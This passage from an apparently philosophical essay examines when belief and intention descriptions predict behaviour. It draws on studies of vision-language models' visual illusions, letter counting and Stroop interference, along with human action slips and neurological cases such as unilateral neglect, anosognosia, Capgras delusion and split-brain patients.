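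Ullman then added "In the following visual illusion" before each question, and the three strongest models reported illusions in all or nearly all of the altered pictures. This is weaker evidence, because the prompt was false and a cooperative person might briefly go along with it. But a person who looked again would see that one line was longer. Ullman concluded that the models had probably matched the pictures to similar ones in their training data. His study used only ten pictures of each kind, so it can show that the problem exists but gives only a rough idea of how common it is.

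Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, came closer to testing whether models know better than the illusion. They asked models and 52 people both which of two things was bigger and which appeared bigger. On genuine illusions, GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 75 per cent of the pictures, while the most common human answers were both correct for 62.5 per cent. The researchers then showed each model fake versions of the illusions it had got right, in which the circle that looked bigger was bigger. The most common human answers were right every time, but GPT-4o got both questions right for 14 per cent of the fakes and Claude 3.5 for none. The models nearly always said correctly which circle looked bigger but wrongly said that the two were the same size.

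So the apparent knowledge about the picture was knowledge about illusions in general. Newer models made the same mistake. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 27 illusions, and counted an answer as correct only if the model also answered the opposite question correctly ("are they the same?" and "are they different?"). GPT-5 scored 92 per cent on the original figures and 4 per cent on versions changed to reverse the right answer. Poor perception explains only part of this. With the misleading context removed, such as the surrounding circles, GPT-5 scored 97 per cent on the unchanged pictures and 52 per cent on the changed ones.

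They also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On illusions of size, GPT-5's score on the changed figures rose by 64 percentage points, but its score on the originals fell by 84. A person who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines can see them as unequal while knowing they are equal. GPT-5 seemed to use either what it remembered or what it saw, depending on the instruction. Other models behaved differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better on the changed figures than on the originals, but was right only about half the time on both.

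A model can also fail to use a measurement it has helped to make. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, gave models from Google's Gemini Flash family a tool for drawing lines on a picture. When asked whether a line was straight, the models usually drew a straight reference line in the right place. They often then reported that the target line was straight too, although it visibly curved away from the reference. This resembles the carpenter who measures and then ignores the result. Wang and Wang think the models' expectations about such figures overrode the evidence, but they didn't count how often this happened, and a model that couldn't see a slight curve would make the same mistake.

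Editing the picture helps more. Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, cut away or covered the misleading parts of each figure, drew guide lines and took a majority vote over five answers from Claude Opus 4.6. The model then reached 99 per cent on original illusions and 82 per cent on altered ones. Some of this success came from the researchers, who instructed the model to answer that the lines in the Müller-Lyer figure were equal unless the difference was "truly dramatic".

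The best evidence that a model can separate how things are from how they look comes from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, drew 300 new pictures based on 25 illusions and collected 460,800 answers. When asked which line was *actually* longer, or the equivalent for other illusions, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1 per cent of the time. Haiku did so 3 per cent of the time when it could reason before answering and 13 per cent when it couldn't. When Watanabe correctly told the models that the lines were the same length and asked which one *looked* longer, Sonnet gave the illusory answer almost 90 per cent of the time. This wording invites the model to pick a line, but whenever Sonnet picked one in the Müller-Lyer figure, it picked the one that people see as longer, and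 its choice switched when Watanabe swapped the fins.

This superficially resembles the human viewer, who says that the lines are equal and that one of them looks longer. Watanabe points out that the models may only have learned how people describe such figures. For five of the illusions, the models also gave the illusory answer to control pictures without an illusion. This raises doubt about whether anything looks a certain way to the model, but we can describe the model's beliefs without settling that, as long as its claim about the actual lengths depends on the lines.

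The experiment leaves this open. Watanabe included pictures in which one line really was 10 per cent longer, and Sonnet 5.5 almost always picked the longer line, but these pictures had no fins. A model that answered "same" to everything that resembled a Müller-Lyer figure would have done just as well. Nobody tested Sonnet on figures with both fins and a real difference in length, the kind GPT-5 got wrong.

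### Letter counting as a limit of perception

Illusions also bear on the miscounted letters in "strawberry", which Grzankowski and colleagues blamed on tokens and likened to a limit of perception.

Some evidence fits this reading, since models do better when they have direct access to the letters. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) reports that ChatGPT answered correctly about "strawberry" once it had listed the word's letters in order. *SubTokenTest* (2026) found that models which reason at length before answering avoid the problem by breaking words into characters, and that OpenAI's o4-mini became much less accurate when the testers reduced how much it could reason. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) found that adding spelling information to the numerical codes for a model's tokens improved its letter counting.

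But a model can still learn something about the letters in its tokens. *Models In a Spelling Bee* (Itzhak and Levy, 2021) showed that the token embeddings of two early language models held enough information to spell up to a third of their vocabulary, although nobody had shown the models how tokens were spelled. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that a model could in principle learn how many times *r* occurs in each token and add up the counts.

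The pattern of errors suggests trouble with counting as well as with seeing. Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, asked eight models to count every letter in 10,000 words. The best, GPT-4o, made a mistake in 17 per cent of the words, and most models made one in more than half. Errors correlated only weakly with the number of tokens in a word (0.14 to 0.30), which suggests that tokens were not the main obstacle. The correlation with repeated letters was stronger (0.45 to 0.72). The models could usually tell which letters a word contained, but they often failed when a letter occurred more than once.

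Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, studied the internals of small open models that did barely better than chance at the task. They report that the early and middle layers contained information about the correct count, and that a few components near the end suppressed it in favour of a wrong answer. These models had to answer immediately and were much smaller than the ones behind the main chat assistants, so the same may not hold for those. Still, the failure they report is unlike that of a person with poor eyesight, who never has the right answer to begin with.

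The perceptual reading is therefore only half right. The model has patchy information about letters and is also bad at combining it. This matters less for the belief description than it might seem, because both faults are narrow. An interpreter can cover them with one clause saying that the model is unreliable about the letters in a word unless it writes them out, which helps it avoid the error much as a ruler helps the viewer of an illusion.

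It then matters whether the model keeps the answer it reached by counting. If it says "two", spells out the word, counts three and says three from then on, it had a false belief and corrected it. If it counts three but answers "two" again in its next reply, the interpreter has the same problem as with the carpenter, and no fact about tokens will solve it.

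## Stroop interference and everyday slips

A person who knows that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal can act on that knowledge, even though one line still looks longer. In other errors, a person knows what she has to do and intends to do it, but does something else. These errors are a harder test for a belief description, because the description gets her knowledge and intention right but still mispredicts her action.

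### Stroop's experiments

The American psychologist John Ridley Stroop published the best-known laboratory example in 1935. In his first experiment, 70 students read aloud sheets of 100 colour words. They took an average of 41.0 seconds a sheet when the ink was black and 43.3 seconds when each word was printed in a colour other than the one it named, a difference that could be due to chance.

In the second experiment, 100 students took 63.3 seconds to name the colours of 100 solid squares and 110.3 seconds to name the ink colours of 100 words that spelled other colours. The slowdown was 74 per cent, as *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes, or about half a second per word. Stroop told the students to correct their errors and added a time penalty for any they left, so these times include the time spent on corrections.

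In Stroop's third experiment, 32 students practised naming the ink colours of words that spelled other colours over eight days. Their time for a sheet of 50 fell from 49.6 seconds to 32.8. The practice also made them slower at reading coloured words, though most of that effect had gone when he tested them again.

The usual explanation is that reading is so practised that the word comes to mind before the name of the colour, and the two responses then compete. Children who cannot yet read show little interference, and it grows as reading becomes automatic. Colin MacLeod and Kevin Dunbar tested this explanation in 1988 by teaching people to call unfamiliar shapes by colour names. At first, a shape's colour slowed people down when they gave its new name, but the shape didn't affect how fast they named its colour. After 20 days of practice, the shape slowed people down when they named its colour,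 but the colour no longer affected how fast they named the shape.

In 1990, Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland built a small neural network to show how people can still follow the instruction to name the colour. It had a strong pathway from words to answers and a weak one from colours to answers. The instruction boosted the colour pathway without blocking the word pathway. This boost was usually enough for the network to give the right answer, but more slowly.

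So the conflict mostly slows people down. Some of their answers are very slow, and *Picture-word interference in language production studies* (2023) links this variation in speed to how well a person keeps the task's goal in mind from one trial to the next. Sometimes people do lose track of the goal. In 2003 Michael Kane and Randall Engle gave people lists in which most words matched their ink color, so that reading the word usually gave the right answer. On these lists, people with a low working memory capacity made many more errors on the occasional mismatched word.

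Suppose we describe someone in Stroop's experiment as wanting to name the ink colours and knowing what they are. We will correctly predict nearly everything she says, though she will say it about half a second later than we would expect, which is a harmless error.

### Kinds of slip

Outside the laboratory, the practised response sometimes wins, and the result is a slip. Donald Norman, in *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), assumed that people store familiar sequences of action as units, which he called schemas. An intention activates a schema, and each part of it waits until conditions are right. Norman sorted slips by the stage at which this process goes wrong:

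- **Forming the intention.** A person may specify what she means to do too loosely, so that a wrong object also fits. For example, a man comes home from a run, means to throw his sweaty shirt into the laundry basket and throws it into the toilet. Norman also put mode errors here, such as typing a letter while the computer is waiting for a command.
- **Activating schemas.** A familiar sequence can take over from a less familiar one that starts in the same way. Norman called this a capture error. Someone who has been playing cards counts pages "eight, nine, ten, jack, queen". A person can also lose the intention halfway, and find herself in the bedroom with no idea why she went there.
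- **Triggering schemas.** The parts of an action may come out at the wrong time or in the wrong order, as when a speaker swaps the first sounds of two words.

For *Actions Not as Planned* (1979), James Reason classified 433 slips that 35 volunteers had recorded in diaries over two weeks. He attributed 40 per cent to forgetting what one has already done, such as pouring a second kettle of water into a pot of freshly made tea. Another 20 per cent were failures to check where one routine branches into another. One volunteer set out to fetch his car, passed through the back porch and put on his gardening boots and jacket. In 18 per cent, part of a routine went wrong, as when someone reached up to take off glasses they weren't wearing. In 11 per cent, the person confused two objects and, for example, put shaving cream on a toothbrush. In the smallest group, 5 per cent, the person combined the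 right actions wrongly. One volunteer unwrapped a sweet, put the paper in his mouth and threw the sweet away.

People who keep diaries can record only the slips they notice, so the true proportions may be different.

In *Human Error* (1990), Reason separated slips, which are failures of attention, from lapses, which are failures of memory, and both from mistakes, in which the action goes to plan but the plan is wrong. The distinction between mistakes and the other two matters most for belief descriptions. A woman who drives north because she wrongly thinks the airport is north of the city has made a mistake, and a description that includes her false belief predicts it. If she knows the way but turns off towards her office out of habit, the turn is a leak, because no belief or desire of hers makes sense of it. An observer who knows her habits might still have guessed where she would end up.

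### Why a slip presupposes an intention

Whether an action is a slip depends on what the person meant to do, not on the movement alone. Throwing away a sweet is a slip only if the person meant to eat it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe made a related point in *Intention* (1957) with the example of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's record doesn't match what the man bought, the detective should correct the record. But if the man's list says butter and he buys margarine, changing the list wouldn't correct the mistake, because the mistake was in what he did.

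Anyone who calls a model's error a slip has therefore already ascribed an intention to the model, and can't use the error as evidence for that intention. With people, the evidence usually comes from what they do after the error. For example, the lemonade boy was a believer partly because he would blush and hand over the two cents.

People often notice their own slips. Patrick Rabbitt found in 1966 that people pressing keys in response to signals could correct their errors without being told about them. They made these corrections faster than ordinary correct responses, and then slowed down on the next few signals. In other cases people discover a slip from its result, as when the office key won't open the front door, or because someone else points it out. But many slips go uncorrected. In 1983 Willem Levelt found that Dutch speakers describing patterns of coloured dots corrected only about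 half of the colours they named wrongly. An uncorrected slip is therefore weak evidence that the person didn't intend to get it right, but if someone never corrected any, even when she could see the result, we would wonder what she was trying to do.

Language models can correct themselves too, though less reliably. Ken Tsui reported in *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) that 14 open models failed to correct about two thirds of the errors in their own output that they would have corrected in a user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this difference, so the models could find the errors but often didn't unless prompted. These models had no special training in reasoning. Tsui found that models trained with reinforcement learning on the outcome of their reasoning correct themselves more.

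### Long lists of coloured words

The Stroop task allows a direct comparison between people and models, since both have had far more practice with words than with naming colours. *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (Patel, Wang and Fan, 2025) first appeared as a conference poster, and PNAS Nexus published the full paper in June 2026. Psychologists call the ability to hold on to a goal and override an automatic response executive control. Transformers are the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models.

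GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were shown pictures of one to 40 words and asked either to read the words or to name the colours of the letters. The lists were of five kinds: words that matched their colours, words that didn't, a mixture of both, neutral office-related words, and strings of the letter X.

PNAS Nexus' press release *AI fails classic attention test* reports that GPT-4o named 91 per cent of the colours correctly on mismatched lists of five words, 57 per cent on lists of ten and 15 per cent on lists of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 24 per cent at 40 words, from 76 per cent at 20 according to TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*. People stay at around 95 per cent even in tests that last up to an hour. On mixed lists, the models' accuracy on the mismatched words fell to nearly zero.

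The models still read the words almost perfectly and named the colours of matching words well. When they failed, they mostly gave the word instead of the colour. *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026) gives even lower figures for mismatched lists of 40 words, 1 per cent for GPT-4o and 10 per cent for Claude, but these probably come from the mixed lists.

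In a smaller test in September 2025, the newer models GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did only slightly better and showed the same pattern.

The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a picture of ten mismatched words without any instructions. It identified the picture as a Stroop test, listed the words with their colours and got three of the ten wrong. According to the press release, recognising the task isn't enough to perform it. That seems right, but the evidence is a single conversation, and people who know about the Stroop effect are also slowed by it.

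### Whether a control mechanism is missing

Patel and colleagues infer that transformers are "fundamentally limited" in resolving conflicts over long inputs, because they have no explicit mechanism for executive control. Patel told Dolan that a transformer's attention mechanism can impose only a soft constraint on reading, whereas executive control would impose a hard one.

The models' nearly perfect results on the strings of X are the best evidence in the study that words, and not length alone, cause the trouble with long lists in pictures. Like the word lists, these strings require the models to see small coloured letters and keep their place among 40 items. The matching lists are a much weaker control, since a model that ignored the instruction and read the words would get every one right. According to heise's *Stroop effect*, the models got everything right only on the strings of X, so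 even neutral words may have caused some errors.

The problem could still begin in the part of the model that processes the picture. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* (Teker, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested CLIP, a network that scores how well a caption fits an image, on one word at a time, so it could not lose its place. When the word and ink colour did not match, CLIP picked the caption with the correct word 97.8 per cent of the time and the caption with the correct colour only about 20 per cent of the time. When the letters were scrambled into nonsense, it picked the correct colour about 78 per cent of the time. CLIP's internal representations of images also separated different words much more clearly than different colours. If a chat model receives pictures in a similar form, the colour may be weakly represented before any instruction can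 take effect.

However, the same researchers found that accuracy depended on the instructions they gave Qwen2-VL-7B, a small model that answers in text. With "Ignore the written word and answer ONLY the ink color", it was right on 31 per cent of the mismatched words. A shorter question that didn't mention the word raised this to 60 per cent, and across nine more versions its score ranged from 24 to 97 per cent. The model evidently had information about the colour, and the wording determined how well it used that information. No one would expect rewording to make a person three or four times as accurate at naming colours once she understood the task.

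Models also show interference without pictures, so vision can't explain all of it. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open models a version of the Stroop task in which a written label replaced the ink, and asked for one answer at a time. Accuracy fell from 93 per cent on matching items to 56 per cent on conflicting ones, while people in an earlier study with real ink went from 98 to 93 per cent. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), models had to respond to the middle letter of strings like BBCBB, and were right about 40 to 60 per cent of the time when the other letters conflicted with it. But Hou and colleagues found that the nine largest models, those with at least 27 billion parameters, showed only slightly more interference than people, and the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

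The effect of size is some evidence against the claim that the architecture lacks something, because the large models are transformers too. Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, found more direct evidence of control. People do better on a mismatched word when the one before it was also mismatched, and psychologists usually take this as a sign that conflict makes people tighten control. Hu showed 13 open models pictures of two coloured words and found the same effect in 12 of them. The exception, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, had little room to improve because it got every item right. A smaller model from the same family also got every item right.

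Hu then looked inside a smaller model, InternVL 3.5 4B, for features that became more active after a conflict. Switching off one group of them raised the error rate on mismatched words from 17.5 to 59.2 per cent after a matching word, and from 2.5 to 20.8 per cent after a mismatched one. Errors on matching words hardly changed. Something in the model was therefore helping it to name the colour when the word disagreed, which is roughly what a control mechanism does. Hu admits that the first conflict may only have made the task clearer to the models. The test also used only two words, so a model could have such a mechanism and still lose track of the goal on a list of 40.

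In Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland's account of the Stroop effect in humans, the instruction is itself a soft constraint because it only strengthens the weaker pathway. The distinction between soft and hard constraints therefore doesn't show that human control differs in kind from a language model's, though human control may be better.

Hu's result may also help to explain why performance was so much worse on mixed lists. Every word in a mismatched list reminds participants that reading gives the wrong answer. In a mixed list, reading is often right, and Kane and Engle's participants with low working memory capacity had trouble in this condition. Models that write out the whole list in one reply have an additional problem, because each answer becomes part of the text from which they produce the next. After a few matching words, the answers so far fit both "name the colour" and "read the word".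 Nobody seems to have tested whether this causes the models' errors, but an experimenter could do so by removing the earlier answers.

### Working around the conflict

GPT-5 sometimes wrote a program to measure the colours, and then it performed perfectly. Patel told Dolan that this defeats the purpose of the test, as it would if a person blurred her vision so that she couldn't read the words. He is clearly right if the test is meant to measure inhibition. But a person who blurs her vision does so because she wants to name the colours and knows that the words get in the way, so the blurring is better evidence of what she is trying to do than a good score is. The same is true of a model that writes code when asked for colours, provided that it does so because the task calls for it. Patel says that some of the models were inconsistent about this.

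It is less clear whether working item by item, without code, is enough to avoid Stroop errors. The small models in Teker and colleagues' study saw one word at a time and still favoured the word over its colour, and most of the 54 models in *CogBattery* showed strong interference although they answered one item at a time. The strongest models in Hu's study made no errors, but this was on lists of only two items. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have all been superseded since they were tested. Better scores from their successors might not settle the question, since *What Color Is the Text?* (2025) argues that models which now do well on colour tests still show the Stroop effect if the question is written inside the picture.

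Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf offer a way of sorting these possibilities in *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition* (2024). They warn against assuming that a model which fails a test always lacks the competence the test was meant to measure, and against denying that a model is competent because it succeeds by a different method from ours. They list three kinds of factor that can mask a competence: task demands unrelated to the competence, limits on how much the model can compute before it has to answer, and interference between processes inside the model.

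All three may apply to the Stroop results. Qwen2-VL's sensitivity to wording is a case of irrelevant task demands. A model that must give 40 colours immediately can do little computation, and GPT-5's success with code shows how much extra steps can help. The competition between word and colour in CLIP looks like interference between processes.

The strings of X show that GPT-4o could name colours, and that interference from the words hid this ability. But the researchers were testing a different ability, that of keeping to an instruction despite interference. Pointing to the interference can't defend the model's control of its behaviour, because control includes resisting interference. That defence has to rest on the other two factors, and on evidence like Hu's that the mechanism exists and works when the list is short.

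Patel accepts part of this. "We are not claiming that LLMs cannot do this task," he told Dolan, and he expects that models with more training could handle longer lists. He thinks this would be a task-specific skill, not a general form of control. But Stroop's students also cut their times by about a third through practice, so gains from training don't by themselves show that control is absent. A better test would be whether such gains carry over to other tasks.

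The accuracy of the belief description depends heavily on the length of the list. Suppose we say that GPT-4o intends to name the ink colours because a user asked it to. With five words, this correctly predicts nine answers out of ten, and the rest could pass for slips. With 40 mismatched words, it correctly predicts only about one in seven, and "it will read the words" predicts the answers far better. An observer could keep the intention and add a clause about long lists, or say that the model loses the intention partway through, like a person who arrives in the bedroom and can't remember why. If the failure were confined to coloured words, the clause would be like the one about letter counting. Patel suspects that it isn't, and that the same weakness affects any long task in which an instruction competes with a strong habit.

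To choose between the two descriptions, an experimenter could stop the model halfway down the list and ask what its task was. If it answered "reading the words", it would have lost the goal. If it answered "naming the colours" and then corrected its earlier answers, the errors would look much more like slips. A model that stated the instruction correctly but went on reading the words would be harder to classify.

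## Brain lesions and the partial loss of a belief description

A slip is over in seconds, and the person can usually see afterwards what she did wrong. Brain damage can cause errors that last for months and that the patient denies even when a doctor demonstrates them. Doctors and families still describe these patients as believing and wanting things, but they have to change the description and give up some parts of it.

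### Half of a city square

In 1978 the Italian neuropsychologists Edoardo Bisiach and Claudio Luzzatti tested two people with unilateral neglect, a condition that usually follows a stroke in the right half of the brain. People with neglect fail to respond to things on their left. They may shave only the right side of the face, or leave the food on the left of the plate until someone turns the plate. Poor sight isn't the cause, since people who lose part of their visual field compensate by turning their heads.

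*Mental Representations and Unilateral Neglect*, in Psychiatric Times, describes the experiment. I.G., a retired manager of 86, and N.V., a lawyer of 72, both knew the cathedral square in Milan. The researchers asked them to imagine facing the cathedral from across the square and to describe what they could see. I.G. mentioned the Royal Palace and four other features, all on her right. When she was then asked to imagine looking out from the cathedral door, she mentioned seven features, again all on her right, which was the side of the square she had left out before. N.V. did much the same, except that he mentioned a few things on the left in an "absent-minded, almost annoyed tone".

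If we say that I.G. knows the square and wants to describe it, we will expect her to mention both sides. She leaves out the buildings on her left, but she hasn't forgotten them, because she names them when she imagines standing at the other end. The rest of the belief description still holds, since she understands the questions and tries to answer them. If we add that she leaves out whatever would be on her left, we can predict her answers again. But nothing she believes or wants explains the omission, so it is a leak.

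Bisiach, Capitani and colleagues (1981), in *Brain and conscious representation of outside reality*, proposed that the damage impairs the left half of the spatial framework in which the brain builds visual images. They criticised the alternative that patients have a whole image but scan only part of it. Later researchers have defended a similar account, in which the damage pulls attention to the right even when the scene is imaginary. The review *In search of the disappeared half of it* found the nature of the deficit still unclear after 35 years of studies. The two patients also named some buildings that other buildings would have hidden from where they imagined standing, so they weren't just describing a mental picture. The clause about the left is useful whichever account is right.

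### The arm that the patient says she can move

Some paralysed people deny that they are paralysed, a condition neurologists call anosognosia. According to *The neurological implications of metacognition*, it occurs in 10 to 18 per cent of patients with weakness on one side of the body soon after a stroke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) describes FD, a woman whom the neurologist Vilayanur Ramachandran wrote about in 1996. She couldn't move her left arm and needed a wheelchair, but when he asked, she said she could walk and clap her hands.

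Ascribing to FD the false belief that her left arm works predicts her answers, and in patients like her it predicts some actions too. In the 1990s Ramachandran offered several such patients a choice between a one-handed task with a small reward and a two-handed task with a larger one. They chose the two-handed task, failed at it, and chose it again when he repeated the offer. But an ordinary false belief would not have survived the first failure, just as someone who thinks the Müller-Lyer lines are unequal changes her mind when she measures them.

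Other behaviour suggests that some of these patients are partly aware of their impairment. They often avoid tasks that need movement when failure would have serious consequences, and they may admit to some weakness but blame arthritis. The philosopher Neil Levy concluded that FD believes both that her arm is healthy and that it is impaired, and that the second belief causes the first because it distresses her. His critics reply that the stroke has probably damaged whatever would have alerted her to the problem, so the second belief may not be available to her. The evidence about how these patients behave is mixed, so it is hard to tell whether Levy or his critics are right about FD.

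Denial seems to be much more common when the left side is paralysed than when the right is, which suggests that distress isn't the whole explanation and points to damage in the right half of the brain. *Bimanual coupling paradigm as an effective tool to investigate productive behaviors* sets out one account, in which these patients still plan movements and predict the results, but damage stops them from noticing that nothing has moved. In 2012 Francesca Garbarini and colleagues asked people to draw lines with the right hand while drawing circles with the left. Healthy people's lines turn into ovals, because the plan for one hand interferes with the other. This also happened to patients who denied their paralysis, although their left hands were still, but not to patients who knew they were paralysed.

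We can't conclude that FD no longer knows what is wrong with her in general, because a patient can be unaware of one deficit and aware of another. In *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect*, Jehkonen and colleagues examined 57 patients with strokes in the right half of the brain. Ten knew about their paralysis but not their neglect, and two knew about their neglect but not their paralysis.

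### The impostor

People with the Capgras delusion say that someone close to them, often a spouse or parent, has been replaced by an impostor who looks the same. In 1997 William Hirstein and Ramachandran described DS, a young man who began to say this about his parents after a head injury, but didn't say it when he spoke to them on the telephone.

Someone who believed that a stranger had taken his father's place would presumably be frightened, ask where his father was and call the police. Some Capgras patients do become hostile or violent. Others keep living with the supposed impostor, do nothing to find the missing person and may even flirt with the replacement. But nearly everything else we would ascribe to such a patient is still true of him. He knows who his father is, remembers their life together and can say that the man in front of him looks exactly like his father.

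Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young explained this in 1990 by supposing that the brain recognises faces in two ways, one that identifies the person and one that produces a feeling of familiarity. The second can be measured in the skin, which conducts electricity slightly better when a familiar face appears. People with prosopagnosia can't tell whose face they are seeing, yet some still show this response. Ellis and Young predicted the opposite pattern in Capgras patients, and *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series* notes that Ellis and colleagues later confirmed it. The patients recognised familiar faces, but their skin responded no more to these than to strangers' faces.

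A missing feeling can't fully explain why patients claim that their relatives are impostors. Daniel Tranel and colleagues reported in 1995 that some patients with damage to the frontal lobes also lack the skin response but don't make this claim. Many researchers therefore think that patients with the delusion have a second fault in how they evaluate the idea once it has occurred to them. Researchers disagree about why that fault should affect one idea and leave most others alone.

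### The shovel and the chicken

Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. Afterwards each hemisphere can receive information that the other doesn't have, and usually only the left can speak. In an experiment by Michael Gazzaniga, a patient's left hemisphere saw a chicken claw while his right hemisphere saw a snowy scene. When he had to point to related pictures, his right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, chose a chicken, and his left hand chose a shovel. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* reports that when the experimenter asked him why, he replied that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

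An intentional description wrongly predicts that the split-brain patient will either know his own reason or say that he doesn't. But the experimenter could have used it to predict both choices, which were sensible given the instruction and what each hemisphere had seen. She only needed to keep track of which hemisphere had the information. *The corpus callosum and creativity revisited* points out that the patient's deficits rarely show in ordinary social situations, so keeping track of this is seldom necessary outside the laboratory.

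The cut explains why the speaking hemisphere didn't know about the snow, but not why the patient made up a reason. Gazzaniga proposed that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a system that connects pieces of information into a story rather than leaving things uncertain. This is partly a name for what he observed, and a full explanation would have to include how the system works. Still, the proposal lets an observer predict that such a patient will give a plausible reason, which may be false.

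### Whether a delusion is a belief

Philosophers disagree about how to describe a Capgras patient who says an impostor has replaced his wife but lives peacefully with her. Most clinicians call the delusion a belief. Some philosophers object that beliefs fit with a person's other beliefs, respond to evidence and guide action, and that the delusion often does none of these things.

Gregory Currie suggested that the patient imagines that his wife has been replaced and mistakes the imagining for a belief. This would explain why he doesn't act on it, since people can imagine things that conflict with everything they believe without acting on them. John Campbell was more concerned with what the patient means. We ordinarily check whether a woman is someone's wife by, for instance, asking if she remembers their wedding. A patient who says "that isn't my wife" and takes no interest in such checks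 may not be using the words as we do. Campbell compared delusions to the basic assumptions that people use to test other claims but don't put to the test. If he is right, the delusion changes what the patient counts as evidence, rather than being a conclusion he draws from a strange feeling.

The best case against Currie comes from patients who act on their delusions. One man thought that he had a second head, belonging to his wife's gynaecologist. He attacked it with an axe, then tried to shoot it off, and was hospitalised with gunshot wounds. People with delusions of persecution leave their jobs and move house to escape their enemies. *In Defence of Modest Doxasticism About Delusions* (Bortolotti 2011) argues that imagining an alien attack may frighten someone briefly but doesn't make them rearrange their life.

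Bortolotti also accuses her opponents of double standards. Ordinary people hold on to theories against the evidence, keep inconsistent opinions apart and fail to do what they say they believe in. If these faults stop a delusion from counting as a belief, much of what everyone believes shouldn't count either. She says patients may fail to act on a delusion for other reasons, since depression, flat emotion and lack of motivation often accompany delusions. Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie defended the same conclusion in 2005, arguing that belief leads to typical behaviour only when other things are equal, which they often aren't in these patients. Someone who feels no warmth towards his wife's face, for example, may feel little urge to search for her.

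This defence is strong, but it could excuse any failure, just as a defender of a language model can attribute every failure to performance. Low motivation is a convincing explanation for the patient's inaction about the impostor if he also does little about things he plainly believes, but it looks weak if he pursues everything else energetically.

In *Mad Belief?* (2011), Eric Schwitzgebel argues that some delusions are neither quite beliefs nor quite something else. He imagines Daiyu, who supposedly believes that most pearls are white. She denies it, wouldn't recommend pearls to a friend who wanted white jewellery, and draws no conclusions from it. The only effects of her "belief" are that she flushes on one side of her body when she talks on the telephone and says "seventeen" when asked for a number. Schwitzgebel thinks she obviously doesn't believe it, because to believe something is to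 be disposed to act, feel and reason in certain ways. A series of cases could run gradually from Daiyu to an ordinary person who does believe it. Unless there is a sharp line in the series, some people in the middle are in between believing and not believing. Schwitzgebel compares this to saying whether a man of five foot eleven is tall, when it is often best just to give his height.

The category also includes people who aren't ill. Schwitzgebel's other example is Juliet, who sincerely says that all races are equally intelligent but is surprised whenever a black person says something clever.

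Bortolotti replied that a yes-or-no notion of belief is more practical, because courts and doctors need to know whether patients are responsible for their actions. Schwitzgebel had already answered that if a case is complicated, a theory that makes it look simple is misleading. They disagree less than this suggests, since Bortolotti accepts that delusions the patient barely endorses are borderline cases and insists only that typical delusions are beliefs.

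Everyday usage seems to favour Bortolotti. Rose, Machery and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioral Circumscription and the Folk Psychology of Belief*, gave more than 5,000 people in 22 countries a story about Don, who says after a brain injury that an impostor has replaced his wife. In one version he refuses to eat or sleep with her, and 91 per cent said that he believed it. In the other he carries on as before, and 80 per cent still said that he believed it. The researchers conclude that people judge belief by sincere assertion and largely disregard other behaviour. But participants could only choose between "believes" and "does not believe", so nobody could give Schwitzgebel's answer. The study also measures how people use the word "believe", and they may use it badly when a sincere assertion does not reliably predict what someone will do.

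### How clinicians withdraw an ascription

Clinicians withdraw or qualify a few of the beliefs they ascribe to these patients and keep the others. Courts can do the same. In 1993 an English court heard the case of a man with paranoid schizophrenia who believed that he had been a great doctor and who refused to let surgeons amputate his gangrenous foot. The judge upheld the refusal because he decided that, despite the delusion, the man understood and believed what the surgeons had told him and could weigh it up.

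Stich described the case of Mrs T. in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*. She was young when an assassin killed President McKinley in 1901, and she often talked about it. In old age she gradually lost her memory. Shortly before she died, she could still answer "McKinley was assassinated" when someone asked what had happened to him, but she didn't know whether he was alive or dead, or what an assassination was. Most people would say that by then she no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated, though there was no particular day on which she stopped believing it.

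These cases suggest roughly when we should stop ascribing a belief. I.G.'s knowledge of the square predicts what she will say except on occasions we can specify in advance, so we keep the ascription and add a clause for the exceptions. The peaceful Capgras patient's "belief" predicts what he will say and perhaps how he feels, but not what he will do. It is more accurate to list what we can expect of him than to say simply that he has the belief or lacks it. Mrs T.'s "belief" predicts only one sentence, and we should drop the ascription. If this is true of most of what a person says, and she contradicts herself from minute to minute and tells us nothing that bears on what she does next, belief descriptions are of little use. Her carers have to rely on her habits and physical condition, as Dennett's asylum attendant does with his contrary patient.

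The size of a brain injury is a poor guide to how much of a belief description is lost. A person still seems ordinary in everyday life after the largest connection between the two halves of the brain is cut, while a much smaller lesion can make a patient say that she is clapping with a paralysed hand.

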